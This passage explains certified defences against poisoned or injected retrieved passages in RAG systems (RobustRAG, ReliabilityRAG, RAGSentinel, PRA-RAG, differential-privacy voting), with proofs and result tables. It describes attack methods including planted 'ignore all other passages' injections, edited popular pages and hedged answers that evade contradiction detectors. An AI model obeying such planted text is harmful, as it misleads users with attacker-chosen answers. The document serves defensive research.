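The certificate for the question is the largest provable τ. A value of 0 guarantees nothing. For a short question, a value of 1 means the answer will contain the right name whatever the attacker adds.

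The proof shows that whatever passages an attacker writes, only a limited number of final answers are possible, and τ is the lowest score among them. The proof requires a model that always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers had the model choose the most likely token at every step. Commercial assistants are not always this consistent.

### A vote among ten passages

For a multiple-choice question, RobustRAG takes a simple vote. Suppose k = 10 and k′ = 1, and the nine remaining original passages produce five votes for Everest, three for K2 and one for Kilimanjaro. The planted passage can raise K2 to four votes at most, so Everest still wins. In general, the winner can't change if its lead among the remaining original passages is greater than k′. A planted instruction to ignore all other passages can't affect the other votes, because the model reads it only when answering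 from that passage.

For k′ = 2, we have to recount the votes of the top eight passages, because a second planted passage also pushes out the original ninth. The result depends on how the ninth passage voted, so it is not enough to compare the same lead of two votes with the larger k′.

| Ninth passage's vote | Everest, K2, Kilimanjaro in the top eight | Lead | Safe against two planted passages? |
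|---|---|---|---|
| Everest | 4, 3, 1 | 1 | No |
| K2 | 5, 2, 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Kilimanjaro | 5, 3, 0 | 2 | No, because K2 could tie |

Votes are harder to count when answers are free text. "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" and "Everest is the highest" are all correct, but a program that compares whole answers would treat them as three different candidates. RobustRAG can combine such answers using either keywords or tokens.

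### Combining answers by keyword

The keyword method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question from each passage separately, or replies "I don't know".
2. Software extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within an answer adds nothing to its count.
3. The system keeps every keyword whose count is at least μ = min(αn, β), where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short questions, the researchers set α = 0.2 and β = 3.
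4. The model answers the question again from an alphabetical list of the kept keywords, without seeing any passages.

Suppose the nine original passages and one planted passage all produce answers. Then n = 10 and μ = min(2, 3) = 2. The table covers only place names.

| Keyword | Count from the nine original passages | Highest count with the planted passage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everest | 8 | 9 | Always kept |
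| Nepal | 2 | 3 | Always kept |
| Kilimanjaro | 1 | 2 | Attacker decides |
| K2 | 1 | 2 | Attacker decides |
| Fuji | 0 | 1 | Never kept |

The attacker can't remove Everest or Nepal from the list or add Fuji to it. They can only choose whether to add Kilimanjaro, K2, both or neither, which gives four possible lists. To certify the question, the researchers run the model on all four lists and check each answer. If all four answers contain "Everest", then τ = 1. If the list with Kilimanjaro leads the model to answer only "Kilimanjaro", then τ = 0.

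The number of lists doubles with each keyword the attacker controls. With 15 keywords there are 32,768 lists, and with more than 15 the researchers stop and record τ = 0.

The threshold must also be higher than k′, or the planted passages could add any word by themselves. In this example, two planted passages that both name Fuji would give the word a count of 2, which meets the threshold. Even one planted passage can add Fuji if only four original passages produce an answer, because n is then 5 and the threshold falls to 1. Higher values of α and β make it harder to plant a word, but they also discard more genuine keywords.

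### Combining answers one token at a time

Keywords lose much of the content of a longer answer, so the decoding method combines the model's predictions from the passages as it writes. At each step, the model reads each passage separately, together with the answer so far, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The system adds up these probabilities across passages, leaving out any passage for which the model would almost certainly reply "I don't know".

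If the leading token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than a threshold η, the system writes the leading token. Otherwise it writes the token the model would choose without any passages, which we can call the memory token.

Let A and B be the two highest totals from the original passages that remain after the attack. A planted passage can add between 0 and 1 to each total, so it can change the gap A − B by at most 1, and k′ planted passages can change it by at most k′. This leaves four cases:

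- If A − B is greater than η + k′, the system always writes the leading token.
- If A − B is greater than |η − k′| but no more than η + k′, it writes either the leading token or the memory token.
- If A − B is greater than 0 but no more than η − k′, it always writes the memory token.
- For any other gap, the attacker may be able to choose the token, so the certification stops with τ = 0.

Suppose the total is 6.2 for "Everest" and 1.9 for "K2", so the gap is 4.3. One planted passage can reduce the gap to 3.3 or increase it to 5.3. With η = 0, the system still writes "Everest". With η = 4, the attacker can push the gap to either side of the threshold, so the certification has to cover both the answer that continues with "Everest" and the one that continues with the memory token. If the model would also have written "Everest" from memory, these two answers are the same.

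The table shows how the cases work out for k′ = 1 and the values of η that the researchers used.

| η | Leading token for certain | Leading or memory token | Memory token for certain | No guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (short answers) | Gap above 1 | – | – | Gap of 1 or less |
| 1 (biographies, for quality) | Gap above 2 | Gap up to 2 | – | – |
| 4 (biographies, for robustness) | Gap above 5 | Gap above 3 and up to 5 | Gap up to 3 | – |

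With η = 0, a single small gap anywhere in the answer ends the certification. If 1% of tokens had such a gap, independently of one another, only 13% of 200-token biographies would be certified (0.99²⁰⁰). With a higher η, the model avoids this by falling back on memory, which can often supply words such as "the" or the end of a familiar phrase, but the answer then uses less of the retrieved information.

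Each time either token is possible, the number of answers to check can double. When there were more than 1,000 answers, the researchers sometimes scored a random 100 of them and took the lowest score. The true minimum could be lower, so those results are estimates rather than certificates. This applies to the biographies with η = 1.

### Results

Xiang and colleagues retrieved passages with Google Search, used the top ten and allowed for one planted passage. They tested 100 questions per dataset and 50 biographies. Certified accuracy is the average τ over the test questions, so 69% means that 69 of 100 answers are proved to stay correct. An ordinary RAG system has a certified accuracy of zero because one passage can control its answer.

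The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about recent news.

| Task and method | No documents | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, voting | 21% | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, keywords | 2% | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, tokens | 2% | 61% | 61% | 31% |
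| Natural Questions, keywords | 10% | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, tokens | 10% | 57% | 53% | 36% |
| Biographies, keywords (score out of 100) | 19.6 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| Biographies, tokens with η = 4 (score out of 100) | 19.6 | 71.8 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

With Mistral-7B, certified accuracy was 71% on multiple choice, 37% to 38% on RealtimeQA short answers and 26% to 29% on Natural Questions. GPT-3.5 had similar certified accuracy, ranging from 37% to 70% across the three sets of questions, but its clean accuracy fell more. On RealtimeQA short answers, its clean accuracy was 65% with ordinary RAG and 56% with the keyword method.

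A system that never retrieves anything is immune to planted passages, so a certificate is useful only if the certified score beats the score in the no-documents column. Llama's certified scores do so easily, but Mistral answered 30% of Natural Questions items from memory, slightly more than RobustRAG could certify. Mistral's biographies scored 59.4 without documents, compared with a certified score of at most 51.2. The certificate is therefore most useful for questions the model can't answer from memory, such as those about recent news, where Mistral scored only 8% without documents.

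The system may still answer an uncertified question correctly under attack. Mistral with RobustRAG answered 81% of multiple-choice questions correctly and was certified on 71%, so 10% had correct answers that could not be proved to hold under attack. The gap is wider for short answers. On RealtimeQA, the keyword method had a certified accuracy of 38%, but its accuracy was 72% under each of the two attacks tested. Its accuracy under the worst possible attack is therefore between 38% and 72%.

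Those two attacks used a single passage that repeated its malicious text ten times. Against ordinary RAG with the two 7-billion-parameter models, prompt injection succeeded on 66% to 97% of short-answer questions, and false claims succeeded on 37% to 80%. With RobustRAG, neither attack succeeded on more than 15% of them.

The certificate for each question is exact, except for the sampled biographies, but the percentages come from small samples. A certified accuracy of 38% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points as an estimate for similar questions.

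RobustRAG makes at least ten model calls per question, but each call reads only one passage. In the researchers' tests on one A100 graphics processor, it took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. For short answers with four worked examples in the prompt, the time rose from 0.46 seconds to 1.32 with the token method and 1.68 with the keyword method.

Other teams measured a larger slowdown for the keyword method. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that it took about five to seven times as long as ordinary RAG, and *TrustRAG* (2025) reports 11 to 12 times as long. Part of the difference may come from whether the separate calls run in parallel.

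### Reading passages in larger groups

In the first version of RobustRAG, Xiang and colleagues had the model answer from one passage at a time. The later version can also divide the passages into groups and answer from each group. Larger groups give the model more information for each answer, but one planted passage spoils a larger share of the answers.

Splitting ten passages into groups of three gives four groups, the last with only one passage, and one planted passage affects one of the four. With groups of five, it affects one of two, so the answers from unaffected groups are no longer a majority. Putting all ten passages in one group is ordinary RAG.

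On RealtimeQA, reading passages one at a time with the token method lowered Mistral's clean accuracy from 69% to 62%. Reading them in groups of three removed this loss, but certified accuracy fell, though it stayed above zero.

Grouping also makes the proof longer, because a planted passage can change which original passages are read together. Suppose the system reads six passages in pairs: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6. If the attacker puts a new passage at the top, it is paired with passage 1, passage 6 drops out, and the pairs without the new passage are 2 and 3, and 4 and 5. If the new passage is in fifth place, the pairs without it are 1 and 2, and 3 and 4. The certification has to check every possible position and keep the lowest τ.

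### Why five planted passages out of ten are too many

Suppose every passage votes for one of two answers. Let a be the number of original passages that vote for the right answer and b the number that vote for the wrong one. After the attack, k − k′ original passages remain, so a + b = k − k′. The right answer is safe only if a − b > k′. Adding these together gives 2a > k, or

a > k/2.

With ten passages, the right answer therefore needs six votes from uncorrupted passages, no matter how many the attacker has planted. If the attacker plants five, only five uncorrupted passages remain, and even a unanimous vote among them can't beat five votes for Fuji, so certified accuracy falls to zero. With three corrupted passages out of ten, it was still above 50% on multiple choice.

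An answer can win with fewer votes if some passages produce other answers or no answer. For example, four votes for Everest from genuine passages can beat three votes from planted ones if the other three passages contain nothing relevant.

Xiang and colleagues argue that no defence relying only on the passages can avoid this limit, because even a person could not tell which answer was right. Suppose two passages name Everest and two name Fuji. The system would have the same four passages whether an attacker had planted the Fuji pair or the Everest pair. A rule that uses only these passages must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

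The argument leaves out the model's memory, because searching would be unnecessary if that memory were reliable. It also leaves out search rankings and dates, which attackers can manipulate. A defence that trusts any of these can sometimes succeed without an honest majority, but its guarantee then depends on the trusted information being reliable.

The defense needs a majority of passages that are useful as well as honest. *TrustRAG* tested the keyword method with Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. The attack succeeded on 27% of questions when planted texts made up 20% of the documents, 46% when they were still a minority at 40%, and 63% when they reached 60%. The attack may have worked so often against an honest majority because the standard Wikipedia collection often has only one passage that answers a question, whereas several Google results may repeat the same answer.

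For many questions on the open web, honest pages are not in the majority. On a topic with almost no competing pages, such as the one in Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking, the planted page would win a vote, and the correct answer could not be certified.

### What the certificate does not cover

Certifying an answer requires passages known to be uncorrupted and the reference answer, which is used to compute τ. A deployed system has neither, so it can run the voting or keyword method but can't certify a particular answer. Certified accuracy measured on a test set applies only to questions and search results like those in the test.

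For short answers, the guarantee is that the correct name will appear in the response. The scoring rule would also accept "Mount Everest or Mount Fuji", so a certified answer could still contain a false claim.

Editing an existing page is more dangerous than adding a new one, because the attacker can choose which vote to remove. Suppose six of ten passages give Everest as the answer, three give K2 and one gives Kilimanjaro. If the attacker changes an Everest passage to K2, the vote becomes five to four. In general, the lead among the original ten has to be greater than 2k′. Adding a comment to a popular Reddit thread is an attack of this kind, since the thread already appears in the results.

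Xiang and colleagues certified Mistral against the modification of one passage as well as the injection of one.

| Task and method | Certified against one added passage | Certified against one modified passage |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, voting | 71% | 59% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, keywords | 38% | 28% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, tokens | 37% | 23% |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 26% | 20% |
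| Natural Questions, tokens | 29% | 13% |

The certificate is also per passage rather than per owner, so a certificate for k′ = 1 does not cover an owner with two pages in the results.

*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) certifies an agent's actions, such as payments, by counting sources that an attacker would have to corrupt separately, which comes closer to counting the people behind the text. In 2,000 simulated cases, an attacker who controlled one source, copied its false details elsewhere and revised them after each refusal never caused an unsafe action. However, a defence that requires corroboration would refuse to act throughout AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection against agents, because each fact in that test has only one source.

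### Questions that need several passages

Answering from each passage separately works only if a single passage can contain the answer. Consider the question "What is the highest mountain in the country where Wangari Maathai was born?" One passage may give her birthplace as Kenya, and another may name Mount Kenya as that country's highest mountain. A model given both passages can answer, but a model given only one, and using nothing from memory, should reply "I don't know". Ten genuine passages could therefore produce no votes, and the only vote would then come from a planted passage that states a false answer outright.

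Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer. Three later groups, including Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *PRA-RAG*, also ran the keyword method on HotpotQA questions, which draw on multiple articles. The first two result columns of the table show accuracy with no planted text, for ordinary RAG and then RobustRAG. The last two show how often PoisonedRAG texts succeeded against RobustRAG.

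| Test and model | Accuracy, Natural Questions | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Attack success, Natural Questions | Attack success, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 71% → 64% | 73% → 57% | 11% | 30% |
| Quan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 78% → 67% | 76% → 55% | 6% | 23% |
| Quan and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B | 69% → 63% | 71% → 55% | 18% | 34% |
| *TrustRAG*, Mistral-Nemo-12B | 69% → 57% | 78% → 54% | 9% | 27% |
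| *TrustRAG*, Llama-3.1-8B | 71% → 61% | 71% → 54% | 27% | 50% |
| *TrustRAG*, GPT-4o | 76% → 45% | 82% → 54% | 28% | 27% |
| Tan and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 61% → 67% | 55% → 57% | 9% | 24% |
| Tan and colleagues, Vicuna-7B | 67% → 48% | 55% → 44% | 8% | 10% |

RobustRAG lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 11 to 28 percentage points in seven of the eight tests. The exception was the Mistral test by Tan and colleagues, where ordinary RAG scored only 55%. Attacks also succeeded more often on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions in seven of the eight tests. Both results fit the explanation that a single passage often can't answer a HotpotQA question.

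Larger groups could help if the two necessary passages were in the same group. Xiang and colleagues suggest dividing the question instead. The system would first ask where Maathai was born, then ask for the highest mountain in Kenya, and apply RobustRAG to each part. Each part would need its own majority of uncorrupted passages. If each of two parts could be certified 38% of the time, independently of the other, both could be certified about 14% of the time. A successful attack on the first part would also make the system look for the highest mountain in the wrong country. Wei and colleagues likewise leave questions that require longer chains of documents to future work on ShieldRAG.

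The same researchers found that GPT-4o, without any documents, answered 76% of Natural Questions items and 64% of HotpotQA questions correctly, well above its accuracy with RobustRAG. A stronger model may therefore lose more than it gains if the method makes it depend on keywords from separate passages. But the gap could partly reflect the test setup. In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini lost only about six points on Natural Questions, although its biography score fell from 81 to 61.

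These later tests measured accuracy and how often known attacks succeeded, but not certified accuracy. RobustRAG's certified figures still come from Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. The proof applies to any model that gives consistent outputs, but the share of questions it can certify must be measured again for each model.

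## Other guarantees and what each assumes

RobustRAG loses accuracy because the model writes the final answer from keywords or combined token probabilities and never reads the passages together. Most later methods with proofs avoid this by choosing which documents to trust and letting the model read those together. Their proofs therefore concern the choice of documents and do not directly limit how wrong the answer can be.

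### Keeping the largest set that agrees

ReliabilityRAG, the method of Shen and colleagues, looks for the largest set of documents that do not contradict one another:

1. The model answers the question from each document separately. Documents that yield "I don't know" drop out.
2. A smaller model, trained to detect contradictions, compares every pair of answers.
3. The system links two documents if the probability that their answers conflict is at least 50%.
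4. It finds the largest set of documents with no links between them, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set. If two sets tie, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked documents, comparing from the top.
5. The model answers the question from the full text of the documents in that set.

In the researchers' example, an attacker has corrupted two of five documents, and documents 1, 2 and 3 tie with documents 1, 2 and 5 as the largest set without contradictions. The system keeps 1, 2 and 3 because document 3 ranks above document 5. Documents 3 and 5 must contradict each other, since otherwise 1, 2, 3 and 5 would form a larger set. If 4 and 5 are the corrupted documents, the detector found no conflict between 5 and either 1 or 2, and only the ranking kept 5 out. In that case, if documents 3 and 5 had swapped ranks, the system would have kept the false document instead of the genuine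 one.

With a perfect detector, and genuine documents that all agree, the method keeps exactly the genuine documents whenever they are in the majority. The main theorem allows for detector errors. It assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the k documents, and it limits two error rates. Let m be the number of genuine documents and μ a constant below 1/2 that we can choose. Then the conditions are approximately

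false alarms (conflicts reported between two genuine answers) < μ/m

misses (conflicts overlooked between a genuine and a planted answer) < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / (2.718 × m).

If both hold, the chance of keeping any planted document shrinks exponentially once k is large. With μ = 1/4 and four planted documents out of 20, the detector can miss up to 25% of real conflicts but raise false alarms on at most 1.6% of genuine pairs. With ten planted out of 50, the limits are 27% and 0.6%. The guarantee for large k therefore needs a detector whose false-alarm rate falls as k grows.

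For this choice of μ, one step of the proof also needs about 15 documents, but the main experiments used ten. Shen and colleagues simulated small sets of documents, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% or 40%. In these simulations, the chance of keeping a planted document stayed near zero until about three of ten documents, or seven of 20, were planted.

Both the proof and the simulations assume that the detector's errors are independent. An attacker can break this assumption with one answer that avoids conflict with every genuine document at once. For example, "Mount Everest or Mount Fuji" does not contradict "Mount Everest". The researchers tested this attack on a version of the system that samples from 50 documents. When the planted document ranked first, the system kept it for 72% of questions, compared with 61% for an ordinary prompt injection. But accuracy did not fall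 (58% compared with 55%). When the model read the planted document alongside genuine ones, it usually gave the answer they had in common.

An attacker may be able to avoid contradiction in other ways without weakening the attack. In the deep-research experiments, the planted snippet added an invented restaurant to a list of real ones, which contradicts none of them. Shen and colleagues argue that an attack has to make the answer diverge from the genuine documents, and that the detector can flag this. Their argument is convincing for a question with one answer, such as which sedan sells best, but less so for a request for recommendations.

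### Results against other defences

The table shows results for GPT-4o mini with ten documents, one of which contained a prompt injection. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG are the prompting methods that did poorly in the comparison of thirteen attacks. The Natural Questions columns give accuracy on 500 questions, and the biography columns give a score out of 100 for 50 biographies.

| Method | Natural Questions, no attack | Planted first | Planted last | Biographies, no attack | Planted first | Planted last |
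|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67% | 31% | 41% | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| AstuteRAG | 59% | 58% | 55% | 59 | 54 | 64 |
| InstructRAG | 55% | 49% | 39% | 62 | 38 | 63 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60% | 58% | 59% | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66% | 60% | 65% | 80 | 78 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG's clearest gain over RobustRAG is on biographies, where RobustRAG has to rebuild a long text from keywords. On Natural Questions, the two methods are two points apart when the planted document ranks first, which is within the margin of error. When the top document made a false claim about a trivia question, GPT-4o mini scored higher with AstuteRAG (66%) than with ReliabilityRAG (60%).

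With Mistral-7B, the method took a median of 0.61 seconds per question, compared with 0.17 for ordinary RAG. Answering from each document separately took 0.27 seconds, more than half of the extra time.

Only 26% of the pages that Google returned for the RealtimeQA news questions contained the right answer word for word, so to test several planted documents at once, the researchers replaced the other pages with paraphrases of pages that did. They then corrupted the lowest-ranked documents. With four of ten corrupted, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of these questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%. Protection would be weaker with the original search results, because if only two or three of ten pages contain the answer, three planted pages that agree with one another can form the largest consistent set.

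### Sampling by rank

For larger sets of documents, Shen and colleagues draw random samples that favour the top of the search ranking. Each document's chance of selection is 0.9 times that of the document above it. With 50 documents, the system draws 20 samples of two documents each, and the model answers from each sample. The system then applies the contradiction check to the 20 samples, treating each as a single document.

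If wᵢ is the chance of drawing document i, the average number of samples that contain it is

20 × [1 − (1 − wᵢ)²].

| Rank | Chance per draw | Average number of samples, out of 20 | Chance of entering at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 3.8 | 99% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 1.5 | 80% |
| 25 | 0.8% | 0.3 | 28% |
| 50 | 0.06% | 0.02 | 2% |

This caps each document's influence according to its rank. A document in 25th place usually doesn't reach the model at all, whatever it contains. The 20 lowest-ranked documents together have 3.7% of the weight, less than half as much as the top document. But a source with the top four results has 35% of the weight and appears in 57% of the samples on average.

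The researchers also prove a bound for this version. If planted documents have a tenth of the total weight, which is about the weight of the top document, each sample has an 81% chance of containing none of them. The chance that at least half of the 20 samples contain no planted documents is then at least 97.9%.

The bound assumes that the next step succeeds whenever enough samples are clean. In the Mistral test with an ordinary prompt injection, the system still kept the planted document for 61% of questions when it was ranked first, 12% when it was ranked 25th, and 0.8% when it was ranked 50th. One likely reason it kept the top-ranked document so often is that samples without relevant information drop out, which leaves the planted document in a larger share of the remaining samples.

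Another experiment separates the effect of sampling from that of the contradiction check. The researchers made the detector's decisions random by reversing each one with a probability of one half. With the planted document at rank 50, Mistral still answered 65% of RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 9% without a defence. With the planted document at rank 1, it scored 42%, compared with 41% without a defence. Sampling alone therefore protects against low-ranked documents, but protection against the top document depends on detecting contradictions.

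Trusting the top document more can also make results worse. When Mistral wrote biographies with an injected document in first place, it scored 57.5 with the defence and 67.9 without it. Shen and colleagues consider this acceptable because search engines have spent decades making high ranks hard for spammers to reach. That reasoning applies to a new page, but a comment on a Reddit thread that already ranks first gets the thread's rank immediately.

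### Splitting documents before retrieval

Weighting by rank works better if attackers can't easily raise their documents' ranks. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) addresses attacks that add words to an unrelated document to make it match a question.

RAGPart, which has a proof, cuts every document into fragments and computes an embedding for each. It then averages the embeddings in every possible combination of a fixed number of fragments. The system searches once with each kind of combination and keeps the documents that appear in the most searches.

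Five fragments in combinations of three give ten searches. If the attacker's added words are in two fragments of a document, one combination contains neither, six contain one, and three contain both. The proof assumes that averaging dilutes a single altered fragment too much for it to get the document retrieved, so the document appears in only three of the ten searches and loses the vote. If the added words are in three fragments, seven combinations contain at least two of them, and the guarantee no longer holds.

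RAGPart adapts an older method that makes one decision by majority vote. The older proof applies only if the system retrieves a single document, and retrieving only one would make many answers worse. When the system retrieves five, a planted document can rank fifth in every search and still collect enough votes. RAGPart's proof therefore also assumes that, without an attack, every combination would return the same set of documents.

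In tests with four retrievers and four kinds of attack, RAGPart consistently made the system less likely to retrieve a planted document. RAGPart needs no extra calls to the language model, but in the example above it searches ten sets of embeddings instead of one.

RAGPart can't stop the system from retrieving a false document that is really about the question, such as Pathmanathan and colleagues' example of a page that says the capital of France is Berlin. Every fragment of such a page may match the question. RAGPart therefore limits some ways of getting a document retrieved, but not the influence of a false document once the system retrieves it.

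### Removing outliers

RAGSentinel, from Quan and colleagues, looks for false documents among those already retrieved. A separate embedding model, called the encoder, embeds the question alone and then with each document. The difference between the two embeddings is that document's shift. The system subtracts the average shift from each one to remove what the documents have in common, such as their topic. The remaining shifts should then be similar for genuine documents, with false documents as outliers.

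RAGSentinel finds the centre of the group using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others. Like an ordinary median, it resists a few extreme values. The system removes documents that are far from the centre or from their nearest neighbours, and passes at most half of the retrieved documents to the model.

The theorem says that this half will contain no planted documents if three conditions hold: planted documents are in the minority, genuine documents have similar shifts, and every planted document is far from every genuine one. The required similarity depends on the number of planted documents, k′. If Δ is the largest distance between two genuine shifts and r is the length of their average, one of the proof's requirements is

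r > Δ × k / (k − 2k′).

The factor after Δ is 1.25 when one document out of ten is planted and 5 when four are, so with four the genuine documents have to agree four times as closely for the same guarantee.

The condition that planted documents are far from genuine ones comes close to assuming the result. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that it won't hold for every false document, and an operator can't check it for a live question without knowing which documents are false. The condition may also fail for planted texts close in meaning to the genuine passages. Dekel and colleagues found that such texts were more effective in their tests.

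The attacker must also lack access to the encoder, or they could adjust a document until its shift looked normal. The default encoder, BGE-M3, is public, so an operator would have to keep secret which encoder they use. Quan and colleagues leave open what happens if an attacker can query it.

Tests of RAGSentinel covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three datasets and three attacks, with one planted document among ten. Attacks succeeded on 3% to 11% of questions with RAGSentinel and 24% to 65% without a defence. Attackers who knew the method but couldn't query the encoder did slightly better, raising the success rate on HotpotQA from 8% to as much as 11%. With no attack, the defence lowered Mistral's accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points but Llama's by 7 to 15. Answers took about twice as long as with ordinary RAG.

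### A limit on the shift in meaning

Tan and colleagues' method, PRA-RAG, also relies on distances between embeddings, but it compares groups of passages. It forms all 56 possible groups of three from eight retrieved passages, then finds the smallest region that is centred on one group and contains more than half of the groups. The model receives a weighted average of the central group's embeddings instead of the text.

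The guarantee requires more than half of the groups to be free of planted text. With one planted passage, 35 of the 56 groups are clean, but with two, only 20 are, so the guarantee can fail even when most passages are clean. In one test with 20 passages, four of them planted, 560 of 1,140 groups were clean. This was just under half, so the proof did not cover the test, although attacks succeeded on at most 3% of questions.

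When the condition holds, the proof limits the angle by which planted text can turn the averaged embedding. An angle of 0° means no change in direction, and 90° generally means two embeddings have nothing in common. For Mistral on Natural Questions under the PoisonedRAG attack, the average limit was about 70°. For another model, Vicuna-7B, the limits ranged from 99° to 134° across the attacks and datasets, so they ruled out very little.

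Even a small angle would not limit error. "Everest is the highest mountain" and "Fuji is the highest mountain" differ by one word and can have similar embeddings, so a slight shift could change the answer. The experiments also show no consistent link between limits and errors across models. Attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time on Vicuna, which had the loosest limits, and up to 9% of the time on Qwen3-8B, which had much tighter limits of 48° to 60°. However, angles from different models are not strictly comparable.

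The paper also appears inconsistent about its assumptions. According to its description of the attacker, the method does not need clean and planted passages to be clearly separated, but an appendix assumes that every group with planted text lies outside the cluster of clean groups. The claim that the system will choose a clean group depends on this assumption, though the limit on the angle does not.

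PRA-RAG took about six seconds per question with eight passages, compared with 26 to 27 for RobustRAG in the same tests. With 16 passages, PRA-RAG took over a minute, but using a random sample of 200 groups reduced that to about 12 seconds.

### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy limits influence without evaluating the documents. Researchers developed it to protect people whose records are in a database. If adding or changing one person's record barely affects the output, the output reveals little about that person. The same property limits how much a planted document can change an answer.

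Let D and D′ be two corpora that differ in one document. A system is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

P(answer in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in S, given D′) + δ.

Here e is about 2.718, a smaller ε gives a tighter limit, and δ is a small extra allowance, such as 1 in 10,000. Adding randomness to the system makes a useful limit possible, because a system that always gave the same output for the same input could meet one only by ignoring the documents.

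Suppose ε = 1, δ = 0 and the system has a 2% chance of giving a wrong answer. Changing one document can raise that chance to at most 2% × 2.718 = 5.4%, so the chance of a right answer is still at least 94.6%. Changing two documents applies the factor twice, which raises the limit to 14.8%. For three documents the limit is 40%, and for four the formula gives more than 100%, so it no longer limits the chance of a wrong answer.

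Papers define one change differently. If it means adding or removing a document, replacing a document takes two changes, so the 14.8% limit applies. A system could also treat everything from one publisher as a single unit, which would limit each publisher's influence. Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024) say in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* that their method extends to several records from one person, possibly with a loss of privacy or accuracy.

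### Voting on each token with added noise

The basic method of Koga and colleagues, DPVoteRAG, works as follows:

1. The system retrieves 30 to 50 documents, shuffles them and gives one to each of 30 to 50 copies of the model.
2. Each copy proposes the next token of the answer.
3. Software counts the proposals, adds random noise to the counts and chooses the token with the highest result.
4. All the copies continue from that token, and the process repeats.

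One document can change only one vote per token, so the counts have low sensitivity. If 40 of 50 copies propose "Everest", one changed vote and a little noise are unlikely to affect the outcome, but if the vote is 26 to 24, the noise can easily reverse it. Some proofs also depend on the order of the passages, and a planted document may change how the others are ranked. Shuffling the passages randomly solves this because their order no longer depends on the ranking.

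Every token uses up part of a fixed total ε, known as the privacy budget. By the simplest rule, ten tokens that each use ε = 1 use 10 in total. In one example, the user asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is. DPVoteRAG wrote "The Great Gatsby is a" and ran out of budget before it reached "novel".

An improved version, DPSparseVoteRAG, also has the model predict the next token without any documents. If roughly half of the copies propose that token, the system writes it and uses budget on a vote only when the documents seem to add something. RobustRAG's token method also uses the model's prediction without documents, but does so when the documents give no clear answer.

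On 100 trivia questions, a small model, OPT-1.3B, was 49% accurate with DPVoteRAG and 57% accurate with the improved version at a total ε of 10. At a total ε of 40, it was 51% and 61% accurate. Across models and datasets, the improved version mostly needed an ε of at least 10 to do better than the same model without documents.

An ε of 10 is almost useless as a limit on influence. The multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a wrong answer would have to start with a probability below 1 in 44,000 for the formula to keep it under 50%. A single planted document would probably have far less effect than the formula allows, because it still controls only one vote in 30 or more, but the formal guarantee doesn't prove this.

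Koga and colleagues consider this budget reasonable for privacy. At ε = 10, an attack that tried to determine whether a particular patient's conversation was in a medical corpus did no better than chance. The attacker only asked questions and did not plant documents, so the result does not measure resistance to false text.

The questions also favoured the method. The researchers left out any question with fewer than 20 relevant Wikipedia documents, because replacing one of only a few documents would change the output a lot and the method would probably fail. An invented product or a local election often has far fewer than 20 independent pages about it.

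### Keywords and repeated questions

A more recent method votes on keywords instead of tokens, which uses less of the privacy budget because it needs only one release of information per answer. In *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang and colleagues (2026) have the model answer from each document separately and count how many answers contain each word. The system then compares the counts of the words it would keep with the count of the next most common word. If the gap is large enough, the model answers the question again using only the list of kept words.

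One document can change each count by at most one, so it can narrow the gap by at most two. Suppose the least common word on the list appears in 12 answers and the next most common word appears in six. One planted document can reduce this gap from six to four, but it can't change which words are on the list. The system adds noise before checking that the gap is larger than two, so in practice the gap needs to be wider. If the check fails, the system releases no keywords and the model answers from memory.

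The procedure is similar to RobustRAG's keyword method, but the protection is a limit on probabilities. Tang and colleagues tested it on two question sets with three models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and report a strong balance between privacy and accuracy. Most correct answers in those sets are one to four tokens long, so the results may not carry over to long reports.

Privacy is harder to protect across many questions, because someone can combine the answers to learn about a document. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PRIVATE-RAG*, found that applying DPSparseVoteRAG separately to each question could require a total ε of 1,000 to give useful answers. Their methods give each document its own privacy budget and draw on it only when the document passes a relevance threshold for a question. This let them answer hundreds of questions with a total ε of about 10, because most documents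 in the two standard question sets were relevant to only one or two of the 100 questions.

Once a document has used up its budget, the system stops retrieving it. This makes sense for a patient's record but not for a reliable public page that many people need. A system designed only to limit influence could reset the budget for each question, because the effect on one answer depends on the ε used for that answer. The total would still matter for a deep-research agent that combines many searches into one report. If each of 30 steps used ε = 1 and the same planted document could affect all of them, adding these values would give the report an ε of 30.

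### How the guarantees compare

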